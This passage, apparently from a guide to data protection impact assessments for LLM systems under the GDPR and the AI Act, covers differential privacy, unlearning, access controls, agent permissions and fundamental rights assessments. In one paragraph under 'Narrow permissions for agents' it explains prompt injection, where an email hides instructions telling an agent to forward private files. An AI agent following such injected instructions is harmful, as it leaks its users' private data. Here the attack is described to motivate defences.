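Phone numbers are easiest to protect before training. Barberá recommends removing details the model does not need, such as card numbers, email addresses and names. Filters are inexpensive, but one that catches 98% of the phone numbers in a dataset containing a million of them still leaves 20,000 behind. When checking samples, the developer should therefore record how much the filter missed.

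Deduplication removes repeated passages, which models are more likely to memorise. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) concludes from earlier research that this only partly solves the problem. A model can memorise a passage it has seen once, and a search for exact matches misses copies with small differences. Training on the cleaned text several times also reintroduces repetition.

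Deduplication is still worth doing before fine-tuning. Support tickets often contain whole email threads, in which every reply quotes the messages before it, so one customer's complaint about an illness may appear ten times. Removing the quoted text takes little effort and loses no information.

Barberá also suggests considering a smaller model, and *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) offers some support for this. In tests of 200 people's data on 15 models, memorisation increased with model size and with the amount of information about the person on the web.

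### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can influence the result of training. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, give the standard definition. Take a training procedure M and any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one person's data. For every set A of possible results:

P(M(D) ∈ A) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ A) + δ

The smaller ε is, the harder it is to tell from the finished model whether a particular record was in the data. The second parameter, δ, is a very small allowance for exceptions. To provide this protection, the training software calculates separately how each example would change the model, shrinks any change above a fixed size, and adds random noise to the total.

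The definition sets a limit on membership inference:

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

With a negligible δ, the limits are:

| ε | Highest true positive rate at 0.1% false positives | At 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 7.4% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 8 | No useful limit | No useful limit |

At ε = 8 and 0.1% false positives, the formula gives an upper limit of 298% true positives, which offers no protection because the rate can't exceed 100% anyway. A clinic that wants a guarantee of at most 1% true positives at 0.1% false positives needs an ε of about 2.3 or less. A model with a higher ε may still resist the attacks in a test, but the clinic would then be relying on the test alone, without that guarantee.

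A large ε can be more useful against extraction. Che and colleagues show that the protection depends on how easily an attacker could guess the secret without the model. If δ is zero, the chance of success with the model is at most e^ε times the chance of guessing correctly without it. For a random nine-digit number and a single guess, ε = 8 limits the chance of success to about three in a million. For a yes-or-no fact, such as whether somebody has diabetes, guessing already succeeds half the time, so the same ε adds practically no protection.

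Differential privacy can make a model less useful. Google used it throughout the pre-training of VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters, with ε of at most 2. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports that tests on about a million training passages detected no memorisation, although every Gemma model trained without differential privacy showed some. VaultGemma scored 11.24 on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, against 39.75 for the ordinary Gemma 3 1B. Sinha and colleagues judged it about as useful overall as non-private models from about five years earlier.

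The lost knowledge can also lead models to make false statements. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had models write encyclopedia articles and checked each statement. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's statements were correct, against 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model that predates the articles used for checking. Gemma 3 was also trained on different data from VaultGemma, so the gap is not purely due to differential privacy, but a larger Gemma 2 model trained on the same mixture as VaultGemma scored 50.3%.

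The loss was smaller with fine-tuning. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. On recent AI topics, 37.7% of the model's statements were correct without differential privacy, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 32.9%, so fine-tuning at ε = 8 may not have added any knowledge of these topics. A company could therefore lose accuracy at a setting that gives no useful limit on membership inference.

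In a further experiment, the small model GPT-2 learned none of the invented facts it was trained on when ε was 13 or less, even when each fact appeared 60 times in every pass. Differentially private training is meant to have this effect on a fact about one customer. The result suggests that a company could use differentially private fine-tuning to teach tone and format, and RAG to supply the facts.

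VaultGemma's differential privacy guarantee applies to a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not to a person. If text about someone appears in several sequences, the simplest bound multiplies ε by the number of sequences, so an ε of 2 becomes 8 for a person who appears in four. VaultGemma's training could also include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts separately. A company that fine-tunes on support tickets should therefore treat all of one customer's tickets as a single record. Applying differential privacy only during fine-tuning does not protect people who appear in the pre-training text.

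The guarantee also depends on correct code. Cebere and colleagues examined 12 open-source libraries and found 13 errors that weakened the promised protection. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), published by NIST, provides official US guidance for judging such promises. It mentions that vendors may promise to make re-identification impossible. A buyer should ask what the values of ε and δ are, what counts as one record, which training stages the guarantee covers and who checked the code.

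### Unlearning

Unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model. The reliable way is to retrain the model without the data, but doing this for every erasure request is too expensive for a large model. Barberá describes a cheaper version called SISA, in which the developer divides the data into parts before training and later retrains only on the part that contained the record to be erased. Approximate methods instead adjust the trained model until it stops giving the unwanted answers.

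*On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such adjustments erase the data or hide them. The researchers invented 400 people, trained models to memorise their birth years, blood types, postcodes and social insurance numbers, and then applied five unlearning methods to some of the details. After one method, the model answered questions about the postcodes with nonsense, but the researchers could still recover up to 97% of them with direct access to the model. A model retrained without the details showed no trace of them.

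The 97% figure is rough because it is based on the postcodes of only five people. The contrast with retraining is more informative and appeared for all four kinds of data. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) likewise reports that knowledge remains in models that pass the standard checks.

Hidden data can also return without an attack. Companies often compress a model to save memory by storing its parameters less precisely. Khan and Sohel (2026) simulated this in *DurableUn* for models fine-tuned with LoRA. Compression to 8 bits was harmless, but at 4 bits one model's accuracy on the forgotten questions rose from 2.8% to 26.2%. Their own method prevented the recovery, but accuracy on the material the model was supposed to keep fell to about 4.5%, compared with more than 50% for the usual methods.

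The effect of compression varies. Khan and Sohel found no effect when they merged the LoRA parameters into the main model before compressing it to 4 bits, and Hu and colleagues recovered little through compression alone. However, *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) cites a 2025 conference paper that reported up to 83% recovery at 4 bits. A developer should therefore test the exact version that users will receive.

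Later training can also bring back data that a model was made to forget. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made a model forget the names of invented authors, then fine-tuned it on harmless text. Training on similarly worded questions about other authors' names brought the forgotten names back more readily than training on questions about the original authors' lives. A company that trains a model on new complaint forms could similarly revive details from an old one. In the experiment, rewording the material in many ways before unlearning reduced the problem.

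Newer methods may do better. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, trained models to answer "No idea" while keeping their other answers close to the original. The models recovered little of the unlearned knowledge after further training or compression. The researchers also found that asking each question in many wordings revealed far more surviving knowledge than asking it once. Hu and colleagues did not test this method, and they warn that results for general knowledge may not apply to structured personal details such as postcodes.

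Before a company makes a model unlearn information about a person, it must also know what the model has retained about them. Staufer's method checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to a true statement about someone than to false alternatives.

For now, a DPIA should not describe approximate unlearning as erasure. A company that fine-tuned a small LoRA file can do better by deleting the person's records and retraining the file from the original model. Collecting erasure requests and retraining once a month may be affordable. Until the next retraining, a filter can block answers that contain the person's data.

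### Output filters

An output filter is quick to change and works well against a known false statement about a named person. However, Che and colleagues note that filters for word-for-word copies hide memorisation without removing it, and a paraphrase may get past the filter.

Barberá points out that blocking a name can affect everyone who shares it, so the filter should also take context into account. The list of blocked names needs protection, since it may reveal who asked a company to forget them.

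### Documents, logs and memory

Training measures do not protect a letter that the search software puts into the prompt, so the housing association has to control access before the text reaches the model. The search software should use the tenant's verified login to return only documents that this tenant may see. Another tenant's letter then cannot reach the answer through the search, however the user words the question. An instruction such as "do not reveal other tenants' data" cannot replace this control, because the model may fail to follow it.

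The rules are simple, but applying them to old archives can take a lot of work. Some letters concern several tenants, and others have no reliable link to a flat. The association could leave these letters out and instead give the assistant a short repair record with the flat number, the fault and the date of the last visit. It must also update the search index when staff delete a letter or change who may read it, because the index may still contain a copy.

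To test the controls, the association can add letters from invented tenants, each containing an unusual phrase, and use other accounts to search for those phrases. Testers should also check the permission rules directly, because showing that a rule blocks every document without the right flat number is stronger evidence than thousands of harmless answers.

Logs are harder to delete quickly because staff need them to find faults, including privacy faults. A workable compromise is to keep technical records, such as times, document numbers and filter alerts, for longer than the conversations. If staff settle complaints about wrong answers within two weeks, keeping full conversations for a year is difficult to justify. Deletion should be automatic and cover backups and the supplier's copies.

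Long-term memory should be off until the user turns it on. The user should be able to read and delete what it contains, and the system should not store guesses about health or other sensitive traits. These limits make the assistant less personal, but that matters little to somebody reporting a broken lift.

### Narrow permissions for agents

An agent needs limits that the model cannot change. The software around each tool should enforce these limits, so that a wrong decision by the model is blocked before it takes effect.

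| Task | Permission that is too broad | Narrower permission |
|---|---|---|
| Find a free hour | Read every calendar entry | See only free and busy times |
| Move a meeting | Read the calendar and email anyone | Change that meeting; the user approves the message |
| Arrange a repair | Read the tenant's file and contact any company | Send the flat number, fault and possible times to an approved contractor |

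The first of these limits would have kept the agent in the earlier example from learning why the woman was busy, so it could not have told her manager about the fertility clinic.

Permissions also matter because agents read text written by strangers. An email may contain hidden instructions to forward private files, and the agent may follow them. This attack is called prompt injection. The risk is greatest when an agent can read private data, read outside text and send messages in the same task. Removing any one of these abilities prevents this kind of leak, but someone then has to do part of the task by hand.

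Human approval is a useful last check, but people stop reading requests that appear every minute. It is better to reserve approval for payments, deletions and messages that leave the organisation, and to show the reviewer exactly what the agent will send. The agent's access should expire when the task ends.

### Contracts and suppliers that disclose little

Barberá advises customers to agree with the supplier on how and where their data will be stored and what reuse is allowed. The contract should also require notice of new subcontractors and model versions, with enough time to test a new version before the supplier withdraws the old one. Large suppliers rarely negotiate with a small housing association, so it may only be able to choose between products, subscription levels and settings.

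A supplier may still refuse to answer. The deployer can then reduce its dependence on the answer:

| What the supplier does not disclose | What the deployer can do | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| How long it keeps prompts | Remove names, addresses and unnecessary documents before sending them | The remaining text may still identify someone |
| Whether the model memorised personal data | Test it with the details of consenting volunteers and filter the answers | Outside tests cannot show that the model is free of personal data |
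| Where the training data came from | Check published documentation and decisions by courts and authorities | The training may have been unlawful |
| Where it processes the data | Choose a service with a guaranteed location, or run a model locally | Nothing, if the guarantee is binding and covers support staff and subcontractors |
| When it changes the model | Run the same test questions every week and compare the answers | A change may go unnoticed between tests |

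If the association runs a downloadable model on its own computers, it becomes responsible for security, which it may handle worse than a specialist company.

When a missing fact affects only the level of risk, the association should assume the worst plausible answer in the DPIA. If the fact determines whether the processing is lawful, such as whether the supplier reuses health data for its own purposes, the association should not start processing until it has the answer or has changed the design so that the answer no longer matters.

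### Deciding on the remainder

Residual risk is the risk that remains once the measures are in place. Under Barberá's method, the organisation re-estimates its probability and severity and compares the result with its acceptance criteria. It records the risk in its risk register if it is acceptable and reconsiders the measures if it is too high.

This procedure applies only to lawful processing. If the association has no legal basis for letting the assistant search old medical letters, it must find one, remove the letters or abandon the search, even if a complaint seems unlikely. Insurance covers the association's costs but does not reduce the risk to tenants.

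An organisation should set testable acceptance criteria before testing begins. Suppose the kitchen company decides it can tolerate at most five minor disclosures in 50,000 conversations a year, a rate of 0.01%. A test of n conversations without a leak puts the upper limit on the leak rate at about 3/n, so the company would need about 30,000 realistic conversations without a leak to support a claim that it meets this criterion. If it can run only 2,000, it should rely on controls it can check directly, such as the permission rules, or limit the launch to a small group.

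A remaining risk that is tolerable on average may still be unacceptable if the harm falls on a few people, such as the customer hiding from a violent former partner. The company should also ask whether a simpler design would work, because even a small risk is hard to justify if a search page without an LLM would answer the same questions.

If the residual risk is high, Article 36 of the GDPR requires the controller to consult the data protection authority before the processing starts. Article 36(1) is awkwardly worded because it refers to a high risk "in the absence of measures", which could cover almost every DPIA. Under the 2017 guidelines on DPIAs, this duty applies when the controller cannot find sufficient measures to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Their examples are serious or irreversible consequences that people may not overcome, and cases where it seems obvious that the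 risk will occur.

The controller sends the authority the DPIA, along with the purposes and means of the processing, the planned safeguards, the responsibilities of the organisations involved and the contact details of its data protection officer, if it has one. If the authority considers that the processing would break the GDPR, it has up to eight weeks to give written advice, and can add six weeks in complex cases. It can pause these periods while it waits for information. It can also use its other powers, including banning the processing. If the authority doesn't respond by the deadline, that doesn't count as approval, since it can still intervene later.

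A company should not lower a risk score to avoid this delay. The kitchen company's Medium rating would not normally require consultation, but the company's own criteria already ruled out a launch. High-risk systems must also meet the AI Act's separate rule on residual risk.

The GDPR makes the controller responsible but does not specify who should sign off on the remaining risk. This should be a manager who is responsible for the system's use and has the authority to stop it. At the housing association, that could be the director, after advice from the repairs manager and the software firm. If there is a data protection officer, the controller must seek their advice. The officer should not approve the project on management's behalf, because they must monitor compliance independently. If the director rejects the officer's advice, the DPIA should give the reasons.

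The signed decision should list the remaining risks, the evidence for each, any conditions and a review date. "Approved for repair questions in two buildings until June, without access to letters" is easier to enforce than "residual risk acceptable".

### Monitoring and reopening the assessment

Barberá recommends continuing tests after launch, including attempts to misuse the system, and combining them with human review because automated measures are often unreliable. For the housing association, useful signs of trouble include:

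- blocked attempts to open another tenant's documents
- complaints about false or revealing answers
- erasure requests that staff could not complete
- agent actions that the user rejected
- conversations or memories that remain after their deletion date

Each sign needs a person who checks it and a threshold for action. One confirmed disclosure of a medical letter should be enough to suspend the document search. The association must also have a plan for reporting breaches, because the GDPR normally gives a controller 72 hours after becoming aware of a breach to notify the authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk.

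Some changes should reopen the assessment before they go live:

| Change | What to check again |
|---|---|
| New model version or stronger compression | Leaks, false statements, trait inference and any earlier unlearning |
| Further fine-tuning | Legal basis for the new data, memorisation and the return of deleted data |
| New tool for an agent | What it can read and send, and which other tools it can combine with |
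| New data source | Purpose, necessity, legal basis and access rules |
| New purpose or group of users | Whether other legal duties apply and whether the harms are more serious |
| New supplier terms, subcontractor or location | Roles, storage, reuse and transfers |
| Incident or newly published attack | The affected scores and whether the measures still work |

A small change does not require redoing the whole DPIA. The association can keep a log where it answers the relevant questions for each change, and either update the DPIA or record why the old result still holds. A supplier's note that a new version is "improved" is not enough to answer those questions, since a more capable model may also infer more from the same message. If the new version fails the tests and the supplier has withdrawn the old one, the association must be able to turn the assistant off and take repair requests by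 telephone.

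## Using the assessment to meet the duties for high-risk systems

The test results, risk register and signed decision that an organisation produces for the GDPR contain much of what the AI Act requires for high-risk systems. How much the organisation can reuse depends on its role. Suppose a software firm sells schools a system that uses an LLM to track pupils' progress. The system reads essays and test answers, writes a monthly summary for each pupil and flags those who may need extra help. Annex III lists the evaluation of learning outcomes as a high-risk use, and the exemption in Article 6(3) does not apply because the system profiles pupils. The firm is the provider. A public school that buys the system is a deployer and must carry out a FRIA.

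### Risk management under Article 9

Under Article 9 of the AI Act, the firm must manage risks throughout the product's life. It must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate them for both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. It must also include risks that come to light after the sale, and take measures to address all these risks. These steps closely resemble Barberá's method, so the firm can reuse its DPIA entries on leaks, false statements and inferred traits. Article 9(9) also requires it to consider whether the system is likely to adversely affect people under 18.

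Some DPIA entries do not belong in the Article 9 file. Article 9(3) covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through the system's design or development, or by supplying adequate technical information. The firm can stop a teacher from opening another class's records, but it can't give a school enough staff to check every summary. The school has to deal with understaffing in its own assessments, and may overlook it unless the firm explains how long a proper check takes. An entry such as "no legal basis for training on old essays" does not belong in the file either, because it describes a breach that the firm has to correct rather than a risk it can manage.

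Under Article 9(5), the provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls for those it cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. If the software can block uploads of medical reports, the firm should not rely on a warning to teachers. The firm must test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds it has set in advance, such as the maximum leak rate from its DPIA.

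The remaining risk from each hazard must be acceptable, and so must the overall remaining risk. A DPIA that scores risks one at a time may lack this overall judgement. If ten independent hazards each have a 1% chance of causing harm at a school in a given year, the chance that at least one does is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

The AI Act does not define "acceptable", and the provider decides what counts. For an AI system used in education, the provider also carries out the conformity assessment itself, so no outside body has to check that decision before the system is sold. The GDPR is stricter here, since a controller must consult the data protection authority if the residual risk is high.

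Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, compares the Act's acceptance of risk to the way legal systems often tolerate new industries, accepting some side effects for individuals and society in return for the future benefits of investment. The comparison explains the wording of Article 9(5) well, but under Article 2(7) this tolerance does not extend to breaches of the GDPR.

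Article 9(10) allows providers to combine this work with internal risk management that other EU laws require, but it does not mention DPIAs. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the AI Omnibus, requires the Commission to publish guidelines on the provision by 1 August 2027. However, those guidelines concern products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, and may not clarify whether the provision covers a DPIA for a school system. The firm can safely keep one risk register if it marks which entries serve which law.

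### Data governance under Article 10

Article 10 covers the data that a provider uses to train, validate and test a high-risk system. The datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The provider must also document its choices:

| Article 10 topic | What the DPIA usually contains | What the provider must add |
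|---|---|---|
| Origin of the data and original purpose of collection | Data-flow map, legal basis, compatibility check | Little, if the map includes test data |
| Labelling, cleaning and other preparation | Filters and pseudonymisation | How people labelled the data, and what the labels are supposed to measure |
| Quantity and suitability | Why the personal data are necessary | Whether the data represent the pupils and schools where the system will run |
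| Bias | Sometimes a risk entry | Tests for bias, and measures to prevent and reduce it |
| Gaps | Rarely anything | Missing groups or subjects, and how to deal with them |

Collecting representative data can conflict with data minimisation. If the firm has few essays by pupils with dyslexia, adding more might reduce errors for this group but would also reveal more about children's health. The firm can add essays in small batches and measure the error rate after each batch. Once the rate stops falling, the firm has little reason to collect more. The measurements also give its DPIA better evidence of necessity than a general statement that AI needs large datasets.

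A firm that builds on somebody else's LLM can document its own fine-tuning and test data, but not the pre-training text, which it has never seen. Article 25(4), as amended by the AI Omnibus, requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model or component inside it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply fully. A supplier that breaches this duty risks a fine.

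The school has no such right against the LLM's developer, so it depends on the firm to negotiate well. Article 25(4) exempts free and open-source tools and components, but not general-purpose models. A firm that downloads an open-weight model should therefore seek an agreement, although it may not find anyone willing to sign one.

### Sensitive data for bias tests

The firm suspects that the system treats spelling errors by pupils with dyslexia as a sign of poor understanding. To check this, someone has to know which pupils have dyslexia. A diagnosis is health data, which Article 9 of the GDPR normally prohibits organisations from processing.

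Article 4a of the AI Act permits such processing where it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. An organisation must meet all six of its conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not serve the purpose effectively.
2. Technical limits prevent unwanted reuse of the data, and the organisation uses state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
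3. Only authorised people with confidentiality obligations can see the data, and the organisation controls and documents their access.
4. No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
6. Its GDPR records explain why it needed these data and why other data would not have been enough.

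The first condition can rule out many tests on real people. The firm could insert spelling errors typical of dyslexia into existing essays and see whether the system flags more of those essays. If this test is enough, the firm does not need pupils' diagnoses. But dyslexia can also affect how much a pupil writes and which words they choose, so artificial errors may miss part of the problem.

The old rule, Article 10(5), applied only to providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a also covers deployers of those systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The extension is useful here because the school already holds the diagnoses, and the fourth condition makes it risky to send them to the firm. The school can send the firm essays under pseudonyms, as it would in normal use, keep the list of diagnoses on its own computer, and then match the firm's results to that list.

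Suppose the school does this with last year's work from 800 pupils. Teachers know that 720 of them did not need extra help:

| Pupils who did not need help | Number | Wrongly flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a dyslexia diagnosis | 40 | 16 | 40% |
| Without one | 680 | 56 | 8% |
| All | 720 | 72 | 10% |

The overall rate of 10% hides a serious problem for one group. The 40% rate is imprecise because it is based on only 40 pupils, but even the lower end of its 95% confidence interval, about 26%, is well above 8%. The school can report these rates to the firm without revealing who has dyslexia, and should then delete the copy of the diagnoses it made for the test. A new model version may justify another test, but the school would have to show strict necessity again.

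The school also needs a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR and should include the test in its DPIA. Organisations can already rely on Article 4a, so providers can correct bias before the high-risk duties begin.

The *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* supported the extension in principle but criticised the Commission's draft. It accepted that the tests create risks for the people whose data are involved, while undetected bias can harm far more people. The draft would have required processing by providers of high-risk systems to be only "necessary", but processing by everyone else to be "necessary and proportionate".

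| Point the authorities raised | Final text |
|---|---|
| Keep the standard of strict necessity for everyone | It applies in both paragraphs of Article 4a |
| Outside high-risk systems, allow the processing only where bias could have sufficiently serious effects | The bias must be likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, but there is no separate threshold of seriousness |
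| Give examples of systems that are not high-risk but justify the processing | Recital 9 gives one: tools that assess eligibility or score risk for permits and licences |
| Clarify whether the word "may" creates a duty to look for bias | For the newly added organisations, Article 4a creates no such duty |
| Data protection authorities are the main supervisors of this processing | Article 4a does not mention this, but the GDPR continues to apply |

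The authorities therefore got the most important change, the requirement of strict necessity. Without a threshold of seriousness, there is more room for argument, because nearly any unfair output could arguably harm a fundamental right. In June, Stephan Geering, the privacy officer of the education software company Blackboard, still thought that "the balance isn't quite right yet", according to the IAPP.

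### From the provider's instructions to the school's DPIA

Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions for use that cover the system's intended purpose, accuracy and known limitations, the circumstances that may lead to risks to fundamental rights, and the human oversight the system needs. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe how well the system works for particular groups and the data used to train and test it. Much of this can come from the tests behind the firm's DPIA.

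A single accuracy figure is not very informative. In the school's test, the system also correctly flagged 64 of the 80 pupils who needed help. It was right about 712 of the 800 pupils, or 89%, but 72 of its 136 flags were wrong. A teacher who reads "89% accurate" may trust a flag that is more likely wrong than right. The instructions should give the share of correct flags, the share of struggling pupils the system misses, and the difference for pupils with dyslexia.

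Under Article 26(9), deployers must use the information provided under Article 13 when they carry out a DPIA. The school can take the error rates and known limitations from the instructions, but it can't just copy them and also has to assess what they mean for its own pupils. For example, a wrong flag does little harm if it leads to a short talk with a teacher, but more if it moves a child to a lower class.

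The Article 13 information also leaves gaps in a DPIA, because Article 13 does not specifically require the firm to disclose how long it keeps prompts, which subcontractors it uses, whether data leave the EU, or whether the LLM's developer had a legal basis for training. The school needs to get these details through its data processing contract and by asking its own questions. If it wants to use the system before Articles 13 and 26(9) apply, it should ask for the Article 13 information in the contract too, because the GDPR already requires a DPIA.

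### What a FRIA adds to a DPIA

Article 27(1) of the AI Act, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, lists six items that a FRIA must contain. The table below compares them with the minimum contents of a DPIA under Article 35(7) of the GDPR.

| FRIA item, Article 27(1) AI Act | Closest DPIA element, Article 35(7) GDPR | Does the DPIA cover it? | What the deployer must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) The processes in which the deployer will use the system, in line with its intended purpose | (a) Description of the processing and its purposes | Mostly | The decisions that use the output, and a comparison with the provider's intended purpose |
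| (b) How long and how often it will use the system | (a) Description | Usually not; storage periods are different from periods of use | Start and end dates, and frequency |
| (c) The people and groups likely to be affected | (a) Description and (c) risks | Partly | People whose data the system does not process, and groups with particular vulnerabilities |
| (d) Specific risks of harm to them, taking into account the provider's information | (c) Risks to rights and freedoms | Partly | Harm to rights other than privacy, for each group |
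| (e) Human oversight, according to the instructions | (d) Measures and safeguards | Partly | Who checks the output, with what training, time and authority |
| (f) Measures if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaints | (d) Measures and safeguards | Partly; a plan for data breaches is not enough | What happens after a harmful decision, who is responsible and where people can complain |

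A FRIA cannot replace a DPIA either, because Article 27 does not require an assessment of necessity and proportionality, as Article 35(7)(b) of the GDPR does. The school must describe how it will use the system, but it does not have to assess whether a teacher could follow the pupils' progress without it. Article 27 also does not require the school to consult the people affected, whereas the GDPR requires the controller to seek their views where appropriate.

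A DPIA can cover more of item (d) than the table suggests, because Article 35 concerns people's "rights and freedoms". Under the 2017 guidelines, these include freedom of expression and protection from discrimination. Many assessments are narrower in practice. In a December 2025 study, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed providers, deployers and experts about high-risk uses in areas such as education, employment and asylum. It found that many organisations did not know how to assess effects on fundamental rights systematically. They paid most attention to privacy, data protection and discrimination, and often neglected other rights.

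The study also found that organisations relied heavily on human oversight as a safeguard. Its findings come from interviews, so they do not show how common each weakness is across the EU. But they agree with the Council of Europe interviews, in which companies confused data protection with security. A DPIA from a company that confuses the two would be a poor basis for a FRIA.

### The 2026 change to Article 27(4)

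The original Article 27(4) provided that where a DPIA already met one of the FRIA duties, the FRIA "shall complement" that DPIA. Under the AI Omnibus, the deployer may instead refer to the relevant sections of the DPIA or include parts of it in the FRIA.

This saves writing and reduces the risk of contradictions. If the school changes what the system may read, it can update the description once and refer to it in both assessments. The old wording could already be read as allowing a deployer to cover only what was missing, so the new wording mainly makes it clearer how a deployer may avoid repetition.

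The school still has to carry out both assessments and answer every item in Article 27. A cross-reference is useful only if the DPIA contains the information the item requires, so "see section 5 of the DPIA" does not satisfy item (d) if section 5 covers only passwords and leaks. References should also give the DPIA's version and date, or a later edit to it could change the FRIA without anyone noticing.

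The FRIA and the DPIA have different readers. A deployer must notify the market surveillance authority, which supervises products, of the FRIA's results, but a controller normally sends its DPIA to an authority only on request or for prior consultation. Under the amended Article 77, bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents through the market surveillance authority when they need them for their work. A public authority must also register its use of most Annex III systems in the EU database, with summaries of the FRIA and, where applicable, the DPIA. The school should therefore leave pupils' details and descriptions of security weaknesses out of anything it copies into the FRIA or the summaries.

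### The school's two assessments

The school starts with the DPIA. The school probably relies on its public task as the legal basis, but must check whether national law on education supports this use. Essays can contain sensitive information that nobody asked for. For example, a pupil may mention a parent's drinking, and the LLM could put this in the progress summary.

After the necessity check, the school makes several changes. It removes the school counsellor's notes, which the system does not need, and replaces names with codes before essays leave its computers, although this does not hide names within the essays themselves. Teachers can exclude personal writing, and the contract forbids the firm from training models on pupils' work. The school also tests whether summaries mention health or family problems, and finds that a filter removes most but not all such remarks, so a teacher has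 to read each summary before anyone else sees it.

The school then uses the DPIA to prepare the FRIA:

| FRIA item | From the DPIA | What the school adds |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Processes | The route from essay to summary | Teachers use the summaries to offer support lessons, but not to grade pupils or move them to another class |
| (b) Period and frequency | Nothing | One school year, with a summary every month |
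| (c) People affected | Pupils, teachers with accounts, relatives mentioned in essays | Pupils with dyslexia or other disabilities, pupils still learning the school's language, and pupils who miss out on support because others are wrongly flagged |
| (d) Risks of harm | Leaks, inferred health problems, false statements | Lower expectations, discrimination, and pupils who write less freely because software reads their work |
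| (e) Human oversight | A teacher checks each summary | Named teachers, training, time and the authority to ignore a flag |
| (f) If harm occurs | Plan for data breaches | A review of earlier decisions, a rule for suspending the system, and a complaints procedure for pupils and parents |

Item (e) is hard to carry out in practice because, if a teacher needs five minutes per summary, 800 summaries take about 67 hours a month. Checking only the flagged pupils would save time, but any pupils the system missed would get no check, and in the school's test it missed 16 of the 80 who needed help. The school could produce summaries once a term, or drop them and ask teachers to review the system's flags alongside a sample of unflagged pupils. Either option changes the processing, so the school must also update the DPIA.

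For item (f), the school writes down what happens when a parent complains that a flag was wrong. A teacher who did not make the original decision reviews the pupil's work, corrects the record and checks whether the flag affected any other decision. If several complaints concern pupils with dyslexia, the school stops using flags for that group and informs the firm. Article 9 then requires the firm to consider this evidence from the system's use in its risk management.

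The school could judge the privacy risks acceptable in the DPIA but find an unacceptable risk of discrimination in the FRIA. In that case it should not start using the system, even though no data have leaked. The 40% rate of wrong flags could well lead to this result if the firm cannot reduce it.

### Mantelero's model

Article 27 does not specify how to rate the risks in item (d). Mantelero calls the design of suitable methods the "elephant in the room" of the AI Act. He traces the FRIA to human rights impact assessments, which companies had used in other fields, and to DPIAs. The European Parliament secured the FRIA during the negotiations because the Commission's proposal emphasised fundamental rights but, in Mantelero's view, did not protect them adequately.

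His model has three stages. The assessor describes the system and identifies the rights at stake, then analyses the risk to each right, and finally chooses measures and assesses the risk again. The risk analysis uses four ratings:

- probability, meaning how likely the harm is
- exposure, meaning how much of the affected group the harm could reach
- gravity, meaning how serious the harm would be for the people affected
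- effort, meaning how hard it would be to overcome the harm and reverse its effects

Probability and exposure determine likelihood, while gravity and effort determine severity. Another table combines likelihood and severity into an overall level for that right. The combined form from DPD en xarxa starts with a shared description of the project, followed by a separate DPIA and then a FRIA part that uses the same structure.

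The school might rate the probability of discrimination against pupils with dyslexia as high because of its test results, and exposure as very high because the system reads the work of every pupil in the group. Gravity depends on what happens to a pupil who is flagged. Effort is low if a teacher can correct the record the same day, but high if the pupil has already spent months in the wrong lessons. The school can compare these ratings before and after a change, such as no longer using flags to assign lessons.

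*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), a note for researchers with EU funding, applies the approach to research projects. Rijo (2026) reports that it uses four levels of likelihood and severity for each right, without numerical scores or averages across rights. The note carries a notice that it is not official EU guidance, although the headline of Rijo's article, *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, describes the method as the Commission's.

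This avoids one of the main faults in Barberá's scoring method, because a low risk to privacy cannot offset a high risk to education. Like HUDERIA, Mantelero's model also includes what share of a group could suffer harm. The levels still depend on judgement, so the school should write down the evidence for each rating, such as the 16 wrong flags among 40 pupils.

The Catalan data protection authority, APDCAT, published the model as a guide in 2025 and tried it on several cases, including one in education. *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the authority released free software for Windows, macOS and Linux that rates four risk indicators for each affected right. A deployer can use such a tool to prepare its analysis, but the answers may not fit the official template.

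### The official template and the standards

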